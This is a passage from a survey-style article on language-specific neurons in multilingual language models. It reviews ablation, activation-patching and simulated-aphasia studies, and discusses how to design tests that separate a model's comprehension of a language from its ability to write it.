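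Many Type-1 neurons were in the first layers and many others in the middle layers, whereas most Type-2 neurons were in the last layer. Type-1 neurons come before Type-2 neurons by definition, so their distribution within each range is more informative than the order of the two types.

The score is also weak evidence that a neuron handles meaning. Averaging 1,000 sentences removes most of what distinguishes them, so a neuron could score well by pushing all Japanese sentences in the same direction without bringing any of them closer to its own translation. Tezuka and Inoue tested this separately, on sentences they had not used to find the neurons. In an unaltered model's middle layers, a sentence is much more similar to its English translation than to an unrelated English sentence. Switching off the 1,000 Type-1 neurons sharply reduced this difference, while switching off 1,000 random neurons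 from the same layers had almost no effect. More of the difference remained for Dutch and Italian, probably because these languages start out close to English. Type-1 neurons therefore seem to help bring a text to the right place in the shared space. Switching off Type-2 neurons instead delayed the movement towards the target language's own region in the last layers.

### Which languages depend on them

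Tezuka and Inoue measured how specific the neurons were to one language with the correlation ratio. This is the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that depends on whether the input is in the target language:

η² = S_B / (S_B + S_W),

where S_B is the variation between the two groups of sentences and S_W is the variation within them. They treat values above 0.1 as a correlation and values above 0.25 as a moderately strong one.

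In LLaMA3-8B, the Type-1 neurons scored 0.03 for Dutch and Italian, 0.05 for Korean and 0.16 for Japanese. The Type-2 neurons scored between 0.16 and 0.25, and the 100 strongest of them between 0.19 and 0.40. Another count shows a smaller difference, with about 30% of the Dutch Type-1 neurons exceeding 0.1, compared with 64% of the Dutch Type-2 neurons. The same count found that 9% of the Dutch Type-1 neurons exceeded 0.25, which means their average should be at least 0.04, not 0.03. The exact size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but the Type-2 neurons scored higher on both measures.

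Tezuka and Inoue attribute the difference to where the neurons lead. Type-1 neurons for every language push towards the same destination, so several languages can use the same ones, while Type-2 neurons push towards different destinations. The overlap between languages fits this explanation. Of all the neurons in the Dutch or Italian Type-1 sets, 75% were in both, compared with 51% for Type-2. For Japanese and Korean, the overlap was 51% for Type-1 and 37% for Type-2.

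Methods such as LAPE, which look for neurons that are active in few languages, should therefore find many Type-2 neurons and miss most Type-1 neurons. Tezuka and Inoue think it is highly likely that some of the language-specific neurons in earlier studies were Type-2. Switching off the neurons found this way would then mostly damage the output side, as the blocked-expression hypothesis requires. Japanese may be an exception, because its Type-1 neurons are more language-specific than those of the other three languages.

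If many languages use the same Type-1 neurons, switching off one language's set should also disturb the others. To test this, Tezuka and Inoue computed a language's centroid with and without the intervention and measured the cosine similarity between the two. They did this at layer 20 for Type-1 neurons and at the last layer for Type-2. A lower similarity means a larger disturbance. The results for LLaMA3-8B were as follows.

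| Input language | Its own Type-1 neurons off | Another language's Type-1 neurons off | Its own Type-2 neurons off | Another language's Type-2 neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −0.02 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.52 to 0.78 |
| Dutch | −0.09 | −0.13 to −0.09 | 0.54 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
| Korean | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Italian | −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.15 | 0.52 | 0.59 to 0.70 |

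For Type-1 neurons, switching off another language's set disturbed a text about as much as switching off the set for the text's own language. Switching off the Japanese set even disturbed Korean text slightly more than switching off the Korean set did. For Type-2 neurons, a language's own set always had the largest effect, although the Dutch set had nearly as large an effect on Italian. Switching off Type-1 neurons to stop this model from reading Japanese would probably damage its Korean, Dutch and Italian as well.

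The effect was this large only in LLaMA3-8B. Switching off Type-1 neurons left similarities of 0.82 to 0.88 in Mistral-7B and 0.88 to 0.96 in Aya Expanse 8B. In both models, it again made little difference which language's set was switched off. The values near zero in LLaMA3-8B suggest that the intervention changed far more about the representation than its position between two languages. Tezuka and Inoue did not include English in this comparison, so it does not show whether English text would have been affected too.

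Centroids describe where representations lie but don't measure what a model can do. Tezuka and Inoue also found that switching off Type-1 neurons lowered scores on question-answering benchmarks, and that models without Type-2 neurons sometimes gave sensible answers in another language.

### When content and output language become available

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied the same stages without selecting any neurons. They used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model (the donor run) into another run and measures how the output changes. If the copied vector makes the second run succeed, it must contain something that the second run was missing.

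Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They looked for sentences that it translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the same place in the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. They compared 22 pairs of translation directions.

Patching might improve a translation because the vector supplies the content of the sentence, or because it supplies only a general signal, such as which language to write in. To find out which, Qian and Scherrer compared a matched donor, which came from the same sentence, with a shuffled donor, which came from a different sentence in the same successful translation direction. Both can supply the output language, but only the matched donor can supply the right content. They also tried the average of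 all the successful vectors, and a fixed direction from the average unsuccessful vector to the average successful one.

In six of the pairs, the successful direction led into English and the unsuccessful one into another language. Patching before layer 15 had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain over the unpatched output rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. These points are on chrF++, a 100-point scale of similarity to the correct English translation. Adding the fixed direction worked just as well, so the vector was not supplying the content of the sentence at layer 16. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs switched to English, depending on the pair.

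Qian and Scherrer call this signal an English default. The donor prompts specified English, so the jump alone does not show that the model would favour English without being told to. The stronger evidence is that only English and a few other well-resourced target languages in Latin script could take over this early.

Content became available one layer later. In seven pairs, both directions had the same target language, so patching could improve the translation but not change its language. Patching from the matched donor scored 0.43 points higher than patching from the shuffled one at layer 16 and 4.43 points higher at layer 17, where the shuffled donor made the translations worse.

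The clearest result for comprehension came from Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with the same passages and questions in many languages. Qian and Scherrer selected 943 cases in which the model answered a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, then copied the vector from the successful run into the failed one. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled donor, it levelled off at about 0.26, close to guessing among four options. Because the cases were selected this way, these figures don't estimate how well the model reads in general.

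At layer 17, the patched run also gave the same answer as the donor run in 80% of cases, up from 30% one layer earlier. The vector may therefore carry little more than the letter of the chosen option. That would help separate reading from writing, because it would mean the model had read the passage and picked an answer about halfway through the network.

The final choice among languages other than English came even later, mostly at layers 22 to 24. The effect of patching depended on how different the two target languages were. It switched up to 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Patching is therefore weak evidence that the model chooses between closely related languages near layer 24, but converting the residual stream into tokens supports this conclusion. When the model translated from English into Russian,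 the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed between 5% and 10% up to layer 23, then reached 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the last layer.

The same order appeared in two other models, although the transition to English in Llama-3.1-8B happened gradually from layer 10 to layer 13.

| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
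| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token's vector, so their results show at which layer information reaches the position where the model predicts the next token. The passage's own tokens may represent its meaning several layers earlier. Qian and Scherrer also warn that a patch with no effect does not prove that a signal is missing, since other tokens may carry it.

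They also found that, at the layer where copying whole vectors put 76–97% of outputs into English, adding or removing the relevant sparse features left only 0–5% in English. Poor reconstruction is an unlikely explanation in Gemma, where the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors well. An experimenter who ablates a few sparse language features instead of neurons may therefore leave a strong influence on the output language intact.

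### What early and late damage should do

In patching experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the answer to a reading question becomes available at the last token around layer 14, and the final choice of language comes at about layer 24. Gurgurov and colleagues found most of that model's language-specific neurons in layers 17 to 28. Switching off those neurons should therefore spare comprehension, because the answer is available before layer 17, but impair writing in the target language.

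Damage to early layers should have wider effects because every later layer would receive an altered representation of the text. Intact late layers could not make up for a meaning that never reached the shared space. If the damage affected Type-1 neurons, comprehension should also fall in other languages. English should suffer least if its representations already start near the shared space.

Zhao and colleagues ran a version of this test on XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, switching off language-specific neurons in one group of layers at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy in points, with the other languages averaged.

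| Neurons off in | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | −0.5 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle layers | −15.9 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Late layers | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

The early and late rows match the prediction. The early row also shows that damage can impair reading in other languages without impairing it in English. In Vicuna, damage to the middle layers hurt English as much as the other languages, which is consistent with a stage that all languages share.

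The late row cannot show that reading survives the loss of writing, because the same intervention hardly affected writing. It lowered average scores on non-English summaries by 1.1 points for Vicuna, from about 27, and by 1.5 for Mistral, from about 26. Switching off the language-specific neurons in all layers brought both scores close to zero. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore support half of the prediction, that early damage impairs comprehension, and leave the other half open.

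### Reasons for doubt

The three stages describe a single pass through the network, but a model processes its own earlier output each time it generates a token, so writing also depends on reading. Suppose a model with damaged early layers chooses a suitable next token 98% of the time. If errors were independent, it would have only about a 36% chance of choosing 50 suitable tokens in a row. Damage to the early layers could therefore ruin a paragraph even if the layers that produce output were intact.

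Late damage can spread in a similar way. Qian and Scherrer changed one vector while the model produced the first token of a translation and left every later step alone, yet the whole output often switched to English. The model reuses stored information about earlier tokens, so one early change can determine the rest of the text. If late damage makes the first word of an answer English, a model that reads well may continue in English. A rather small loss on the output side could therefore switch the language of a long answer completely. Tests that need only one token of output largely avoid this problem.

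The input and output ends of the network may also share components. A model uses a matrix to turn each input token into a vector, called its embedding, and a matrix to turn the final vector into scores for output tokens. In some models, these are the same matrix. Deactivating neurons does not change this matrix, but removing a direction from the residual stream could remove information that the model uses both to recognise Chinese characters and to choose them as output.

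Even with separate matrices, the output side depends on information from the input side. Harrasse and colleagues traced the late features that determine the output language and found that they draw directly on early features and token embeddings. When they set one language's late features to zero and added those of another, the model shifted towards the second language, although a correct prediction usually required further changes. Damage to these early parts might therefore weaken the signal for which language to write in, as well as the model's understanding of the text. This matters most when the model must answer in the language of the prompt. An English instruction to write in Chinese should be less vulnerable because it names the language.

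Some languages seem to fit the three stages better than others. In all three of Tezuka and Inoue's models, Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, whereas Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with the shared space even in the middle layers. Zeng and colleagues also found differences between languages in BLOOM, where they identified about 46,000 key neurons each for Arabic and Vietnamese and 31,000 for Chinese, compared with 14,000 for French and 7,000 for Spanish. However, switching off the Arabic neurons raised perplexity in every other language by at least 47%, so they were not specific to Arabic.

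Part of the difference may come from how models divide words into tokens. Harrasse and colleagues' models often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the layers up to layer 3 used much of their capacity to put the words back together. Languages more distant from English also tend to have a different script and less training text, and none of these studies separates the effects of distance, script and amount of training text.

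If reading Japanese requires Japanese-specific processing well into the middle layers, the model's Japanese-specific neurons will include some that it uses for reading. Removing them should then harm its comprehension of Japanese more than removing Italian-specific neurons would harm its comprehension of Italian. A dissociation between reading and writing in a European language would therefore not be enough to predict one in Japanese or Korean.

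## How can understanding be tested in a model that cannot write the language?

A fair test of comprehension lets the model answer without writing the target language. Few of the usual measures do this, because researchers chose them to assess a model's overall ability in a language.

### What the usual measures confound

For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

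where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that switching off the Chinese neurons moves 90% of the probability from Chinese tokens to English ones at every step, but leaves the Chinese tokens in the same proportion to one another. Every p falls to a tenth of its old value, so the average loss rises by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the perplexity becomes ten times higher. Yet the model may have understood the preceding text as well as before. An experimenter could check for this by rescaling the probabilities of the Chinese tokens so that they add up to one. If the perplexity stayed high after rescaling, the model would also have become worse at choosing among Chinese words, but the cause could still be either poor reading or poor writing.

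Summary scores have a similar problem, so the near-zero scores that Zhao and colleagues obtained do not show whether the model failed at reading or at writing. A model that understood a Chinese article perfectly but summarised it in English would score close to zero, because its summary would share almost no words with the Chinese reference.

XQuAD and MKQA are question-answering benchmarks that expect answers in the target language. In XQuAD, the answer is a short stretch of a supplied passage, so the model can copy it. MKQA supplies only a question, so the model has to recall the answer and write it unaided. A low MKQA score can therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as poor reading or writing. On both benchmarks, a correct answer in English counts as wrong if the experimenter compares it only with the target-language reference.

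Even models with no language removed sometimes solve a task and then fail to express the answer. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examines single-word translation across 108 language pairs, tracking the language and accuracy of what the model's intermediate layers would output. It finds that failure to turn a correct intermediate result into the target language is an important cause of wrong final answers. The experiment covered only word translation, so the share of such failures in longer tasks is unknown.

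Multiple-choice tests with lettered options come closest to measuring comprehension alone. According to *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023), the test that Qian and Scherrer used has 900 questions about 488 passages, in parallel versions for 122 language variants. The model has to read the passage, question and options in the target language, but it can answer with a single letter.

A multiple-choice test no longer separates understanding from writing if the model has to write out its answer in the language being tested. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, ran Belebele without option letters, so their models had to start writing out the chosen option in the language of the test. That suited their study of undamaged models, but a model that cannot write the language could choose correctly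 and still fail.

Even when asked for a letter, a damaged model may reply with something other than A, B, C or D. The experimenter can avoid this by taking as the answer whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. With this method, invalid answers could not explain the 1 or 2% that Li and colleagues' damaged model scored on chemistry. Presenting each question with the options in several orders also helps, since a damaged model may favour one letter.

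### A set of tests that separates reading from writing

No single test covers all of comprehension and production, but tests with different weaknesses can support one another. The combination below consists of the four tasks that separate the three hypotheses and a fifth task, choosing among ready-made translations.

| Test | Scoring | Other possible causes of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from the target language into English | Similarity to an English reference in meaning as well as wording | Damage to English, or output in a third language |
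| English questions about a target-language passage | Probabilities of the option letters | Damage to reasoning |
| Translation from English into the target language | Similarity to a target-language reference | Correct meaning in the wrong language or dialect |
| Choice among several target-language translations of an English sentence | Log-probability of each candidate | Differences in length or word frequency |
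| Free writing in the target language from an English instruction | Language, fluency and relevance, each scored separately | Poor ideas, or a biased judge |

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) shows how to run the second test. Da Silva and Eicher asked five undamaged models the same questions about 150 articles and changed only the language of the passage. The models always answered in English, so that their ability to write the other languages would not affect the scores. On the harder questions, the average overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.078 lower for 16 target languages than for English, or about 17% of the English score.

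Undamaged models already understand many languages less well than English, so the right baseline for a damaged model is its own score in the target language before the damage, not its score in English. The gap also depends on the questions used. When da Silva and Eicher used questions that people had written to guide readers of the articles, it was 0.152, about twice as large.

Each direction of translation needs its own baseline for the same reason. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) tested models on the six varieties of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 51.2 BLEU points when translating from Romansh into German but only 23.6 in the other direction. This model was intact, so a gap between the directions does not by itself show that expression is blocked. Scores are also hard to compare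 across output languages. Al Ali and colleagues point out that chrF, which measures character overlap, depends strongly on the writing system. Comparing each direction's scores before and after the intervention avoids most of these problems.

The Romansh experiment also shows that a model can understand a text well and still score badly on a measure of wording such as BLEU. Without example translations in its prompt, Gemini translated the Romansh into English instead of German. Its BLEU score fell from 51.2 to 3.2, but its score on COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, fell only from 91.0 to 85.2. Researchers who used only BLEU in a deactivation experiment could mistake the same behaviour for a complete failure to read.

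In the forced choice between translations, the model never has to write freely. The experimenter supplies an English sentence x and several possible Chinese translations, of which one is correct and the others contain, say, a wrong noun or a missing negation. For each candidate y with T tokens, the score is

S(y) = (1/T) [ln p(y | x) − ln p(y)].

Subtracting ln p(y), the log-probability of the candidate without the English sentence, corrects for some Chinese sentences being more likely than others whatever the source. If the model usually ranks the correct translation first but writes English when asked to translate, it has kept much of the link between meanings and Chinese words and fails mainly at choosing which language to write. The candidates should be short, because the model reads the earlier Chinese words while it scores the later ones.

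Tests of free writing need a separate measure of which language the model uses. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) defines the line-level pass rate as the percentage of responses in which every line is in the intended language. The word-level pass rate is the percentage of those passing responses in which every word is also in the intended language. Neither rate measures relevance, so a model meant to answer in Chinese would score 100% on both if it gave the same fluent Chinese sentence in reply to every question.

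Some undamaged models fail such checks. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B, one of the models Tezuka and Inoue studied, often switches to English in the middle of a response, while Llama3.1-8B almost never does. English output after deactivation is therefore weak evidence that deactivation caused it, unless the experimenter has measured how often the same model wrote English before.

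Judging relevance usually requires a second language model, which may be stricter in some languages than in others. For this reason, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) excluded the second model's scores from their main comparison of unlearning across ten languages in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They also asked about every fact in four wordings, because failure on one wording is weak evidence that a model can no longer use the fact. Varying the wording would help here too, since a damaged model may fail on one phrasing of an English question and succeed on another.

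### Controls

Switching off the same number of random neurons shows how much damage any intervention of that size would do. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the language-specific ones and be active about as often. Otherwise the comparison may understate that damage, because switching off a neuron that is hardly ever active changes almost nothing. The experimenter should also draw many random sets, since a single set may be unusually harmful or harmless.

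Switching off another language's neurons tests whether the effect is specific to the target language. If removing the French neurons lowers Chinese comprehension as much as removing the Chinese neurons does, little of the loss is specific to Chinese. For production, a related language is the hardest comparison because its neurons may overlap heavily with the target language's, as Gurgurov and colleagues found for Swedish and Danish.

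Withholding the passage shows how many questions the model can answer from general knowledge or the wording of the options. Da Silva and Eicher also checked for memorisation by comparing results on articles from before and after each model's training data ended. The gap between languages was slightly larger for the newer articles, so memorisation is unlikely to explain it.

A model may also guess the meaning of a passage from names, numbers and words that resemble English. For example, a reader can understand Dutch *water* and *winter* without knowing Dutch. Vamvas and colleagues suggest that knowledge of related languages may help a model to understand a language more than to write it. If so, a model that had lost Dutch but kept English and German might pass a Dutch reading test but fail to write Dutch. To measure how much such guessing helps, the experimenter can test the model on a version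 of the passage that keeps only the names, numbers and cognates. Questions that depend on a negation or on who did what to whom are harder to answer by guessing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an undamaged model answers 80% of the Chinese Belebele questions correctly and still answers 72% with its Chinese neurons off. The eight-point drop looks small, but a model that had lost all comprehension would still score about 25% by guessing. A retention score corrects for this:

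R = (score after − floor) / (score before − floor) = (72 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 47/55 ≈ 85%.

The same formula works for translation if the floor is the score of translations that belong to other sentences.

| Test (invented numbers) | Before | After | Floor | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Belebele, Chinese neurons off | 80 | 72 | 25 | 85% |
| Chinese Belebele, random neurons off | 80 | 79 | 25 | 98% |
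| Translation from Chinese into English | 60 | 53 | 15 | 84% |
| Translation from English into Chinese | 40 | 4 | 2 | 5% |

With 900 questions, if the two runs were independent, the 95% interval around the 85% figure would be roughly 79% to 92% from sampling error alone. The interval is probably narrower because both runs use the same questions.

Measuring retention correctly depends on choosing the right floor, the baseline subtracted from the scores before and after the intervention. If the model can answer 40% of the questions without the passage, and its score with the passage falls from 80% to 72%, the passage's contribution falls from 40 points to 32, a retention of 80%. The choice of floor matters more when the damage is severe. If the score falls from 80% to 45%, the model keeps 36% of its margin above chance (25%), but only an eighth of its margin above the no-passage floor.

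A score near the floor can make an ability look spared when the model never had much of it. For example, the undamaged model might answer 30% of the questions in a rare language correctly and the damaged model 29%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. The damaged model has kept 80% of the original margin above guessing, but losing all comprehension would have lowered the score by only five points, and the sampling error is about three. A strict measure of production can make a moderate loss look total, which exaggerates the gap between comprehension and production. Basic BLEU, for instance, gives zero to any output that shares no sequence of four words with the reference, even if half the individual words are right.

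The gap could also arise because the reading test is easier. Suppose the model uses a single ability for both reading and writing Chinese, and handles each word correctly with probability a. If a reading question depends on three words, the model answers it correctly with probability a³. If a good translation requires 30 correct words, the model produces one with probability a³⁰. When deactivation lowers a from 0.99 to 0.93, reading falls from 97% to 80%, but translation falls from 74% to 11%. Reading retains 83% of its original score and translation retains 15%, even though both depend on the same ability.

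One way to test this explanation is to switch off more and more random neurons in the intact model until its Belebele score also falls to 72%. If reading and writing depend on the same ability, translation into Chinese should then be as bad as it was with the Chinese neurons off. If it is much better, the Chinese neurons matter to writing for some additional reason.

### Single and double dissociation

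The invented results above are a single dissociation, meaning that they come from one kind of damage. The usual alternative explanation is that the impaired ability was harder. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* defines a double dissociation as two injuries, one of which impairs the first ability but not the second, while the other does the reverse. Its example pairs damage to Broca's area with damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs comprehension.

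*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof that a single ability cannot explain a double dissociation. Suppose a comprehension score C and a production score D depend only on one quantity p, and neither falls when p rises. Suppose also that C is higher after injury A than after injury B, while D is higher after injury B. Then p would have to be higher after A to explain C and higher after B to explain D. This is a contradiction, so no single p can explain the scores, however hard or easy the two tests are.

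A double dissociation in a language model would require two sets of neurons. Losing the first would impair writing in Chinese but not reading it. Losing the second would impair reading Chinese but not short translations from English into Chinese, as the input-side hypothesis predicts for Type-1 neurons. The second set may be hard to find for Chinese alone, because several languages share many Type-1 neurons.

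A double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate parts for the two abilities. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to get from written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they relied more on the network's recurrent connections and less on its feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections harmed abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections harmed concrete words more, even though the network had no module for either kind of word. Similarly, a language model without separate parts for reading and writing could still read a language it cannot write, as long as reading depends less than writing on whatever the intervention removed.

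Chance is a more serious problem. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network that has only one mechanism but still produces apparent double dissociations, which are the extremes of a bell curve of results. An experimenter who tries hundreds of neuron sets and reports the two most striking ones could also find an apparent double dissociation by chance. To guard against this, the experimenter could select the neurons using one collection of texts and test them on another, or show where the results fall among those from many random sets. Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation is not generally a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that each case needs support from other evidence.

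### Experiments that damage models as strokes damage brains

In 2026, several teams made "lesions" in language models by disabling parts of them, then tested the models with methods from the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. These experiments are only indirect evidence about removing one language, because the tests are in English and the lesions affect language in general.

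The experiment with the clearest results on comprehension is in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), from October. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then zeroed attention heads in each model until the classifier gave a probability above one half that the model's own story or explanation showed a chosen type of aphasia. They restored any heads that did not need to be zeroed to produce the effect. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts on 11 models.

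Every damaged model then took a test of 15 short items that the search had not used. Five required the word that matched a description, five were yes-or-no questions, and five required exact repetition of a word or sentence. The median score fell from 8.5 to 4, so damage chosen for its effect on output often came with poorer answers to simple questions.

The total combines comprehension with repetition, so the separate results are more informative. They also contain a real floor effect.

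| Average items lost, out of 5 | Qwen3.5 models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Word comprehension | 2.06 | 1.47 |
| Sentence comprehension | 2.75 | 1.37 |
| Exact repetition | 4.0 | 0.50 |

The older models scored low on repetition even before the damage, so their apparent lack of decline is weak evidence that they kept the ability. The undamaged Llama-2 models repeated no item exactly, partly because they added words of their own, such as "Sure!". The Qwen3.5 models are a better guide because they could repeat all five items before the damage. Their average on the ten comprehension items fell from 8.5 to about 3.7, close to the 3.3 expected from guessing.

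Even the comprehension items required the model to write a word such as "lion" or "yes", so damage to its ability to write could have lowered these scores. Multiple-choice questions on world history largely avoid this problem, because the researchers took the most probable of the four letters as the answer. The two undamaged Llama-2 models scored 68% and 72%. Every lesion reduced their scores to between 20% and 27%, about the level of guessing, so the lesions clearly damaged more than the ability to write.

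The damaged models also failed to reproduce the human pattern, in which people with Broca's aphasia understand better than people with Wernicke's. If anything, the models that wrote like Broca patients did worse, with a median score of 2 on the 15 short items, compared with 4 for those that wrote like Wernicke patients. Some of the lesions were very large, including one that removed 372 of the 896 heads in Qwen3.5-4B, and damage on that scale would probably harm most abilities.

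Another result from the same experiment suggests a test for language neurons. The researchers let the removed heads work normally while the model read the prompt and switched them off only while it wrote the answer. In 53 of the 54 cases, the answer no longer met the classifier's criterion for the chosen type of aphasia, so most of the broken writing depended on damage to how the model processed the prompt. An experimenter could similarly switch off language neurons only on the tokens of a Chinese passage and leave them on for an English question and answer. Any fall in accuracy would then have to come from how the model read the passage. Switching the neurons off only after an English prompt would show how much they matter to writing.

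Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, mapped the effects of damage much more widely by zeroing between a quarter and all of one weight matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters each. A language model checked the 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Problems with meaning and grammar came disproportionately from damage to early layers. Damage beyond about 70% of the way through the network had almost no effect.

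The prediction that damage to late layers harms writing may still hold despite that last result, because each lesion affected only one matrix in one layer, and the other late layers may have compensated. Sets of language-specific neurons, by contrast, usually extend over many layers. Roll and colleagues also found that the damaged models differed greatly from human patients. Repetitive loops appeared in 43% of the models' outputs and 11% of the patients', while unclear meaning appeared in 14% of the models' outputs and 45% of the patients'. The researchers did not report a separate measure of comprehension.

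Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, but reported only a total score that combines it with speech, repetition and naming. They disabled up to 2% of the components in two models, choosing those that changed most when they trained the models on patients' speech. This lowered the total more than disabling the same number of random components, which supports their method of selection, but the drop could come from any of the four abilities.

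Comparing a language model with patients can also produce a pattern that comes from the patient data rather than the model. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that predicts which brain injury would cause the errors a language model makes. The method linked errors of meaning and errors of sound to different brain regions. But it was trained on data from human patients, in whom these errors are already linked to different regions, so the language model may not be the source of the division.

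Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, reduced that risk by predicting where the comparison should fail. They added noise to the weights of LLaVA, a model that accepts images, and had it name 175 pictures that 88 people with aphasia had also named. LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, so they expected its errors to match the patients' errors of meaning but not their errors of sound. For six of the eight response types, the pictures that were hard for the patients also tended to be hard for the model, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The two exceptions were the types they had expected to depend on sound.

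The experiment did not test comprehension, but picture naming would be a good addition to tests of language removal. A model that names a picture in Chinese after an English instruction has no Chinese text to read and no English sentence to translate. It also has to produce only a word or two, so errors that build up over a long answer are less likely to explain a failure.

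## What does the model write once the neurons are switched off?

In most published experiments, researchers ask the altered model to write in the target language and then score the text. The scores alone can't show whether the model still understands the language. Readers can sometimes tell from the text itself, because a reply in broken Chinese or in the wrong language may still answer the question.

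### The first scores

The earliest measurements date from 2024 and used models that developers have long since replaced. Tang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-70B an open-ended test, and GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the score in Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 4.18.

| Language of the questions | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Its own neurons off | Most harmful other language's neurons off |
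|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Each language scored lowest without its own neurons, but the damage was often not very specific to that language. The French score fell 1.69 points without the French neurons and 1.62 without the Spanish ones. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score slightly more than the Vietnamese score.

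A low score could mean that the model wrote worse answers, or that it wrote good answers in English and GPT-4 marked them down. The same experiments make the second explanation less likely, because scores barely changed when the model replied in the question's language more often. With all its neurons on, the model replied to Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their average level on Indonesian text, that share rose to 99%, but the quality score rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97% and the score fell slightly.

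GPT-4's scores therefore seem to have depended little on which language an answer was in, although poorer Indonesian prose could have cancelled out a reward for using the right language. If language did matter little, the fall from 4.30 to 2.46 means that many of the Chinese answers became worse as answers, not just that the model switched to English. The model could still have understood the questions and failed only at writing, since garbled text makes a poor answer either way.

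In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, switching off about 0.13% of Vicuna's neurons lowered the ROUGE-L score of its news summaries from 26.6 to 0.37. Mistral's average score fell from 25.8 to 0.21. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary.

Vicuna's scores suggest that it did more than switch to English. Good English summaries would explain a score near zero for Chinese articles, but they would usually score a little higher for French or Spanish articles because they would share some names with the reference. Vicuna's French score fell from 14.2 to 0.83 and its Spanish score from 10.4 to 0.24. These drops fit Zhao and colleagues' description of a failure to generate meaningful content.

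### Why switching off the last layers did so little

The same summaries hardly suffered when Zhao and colleagues switched off language-specific neurons only in the last layers.

| | Neurons off in all layers | Neurons off in the last layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Layers affected, Vicuna | 32 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Layers affected, Mistral | 32 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Average loss, Vicuna | 26.2 points | 1.1 points |
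| Average loss, Mistral | 25.6 points | 1.5 points |

The largest loss for any language in the second experiment was 3.6 points, from 56.4, for Chinese in Mistral. English summaries did not get worse in either model.

This result doesn't fit well with a simple account in which the early layers handle comprehension and the late layers handle production. If the language-specific neurons at the end of the network were responsible for production, switching them off should have been enough to ruin the summaries.

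One explanation is that two or three layers are too few. Zhao and colleagues chose the number with the same Chinese reading test they used for the early layers, not with a writing test. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2-7B, in which Tang and colleagues found only 8% of the French neurons and 15% of the Chinese ones in the last two layers. About half of the French neurons are in layers 23 to 30, which the late intervention did not change. These counts come from LAPE, so they are only a rough guide to where Zhao and colleagues' method, PLND, finds neurons.

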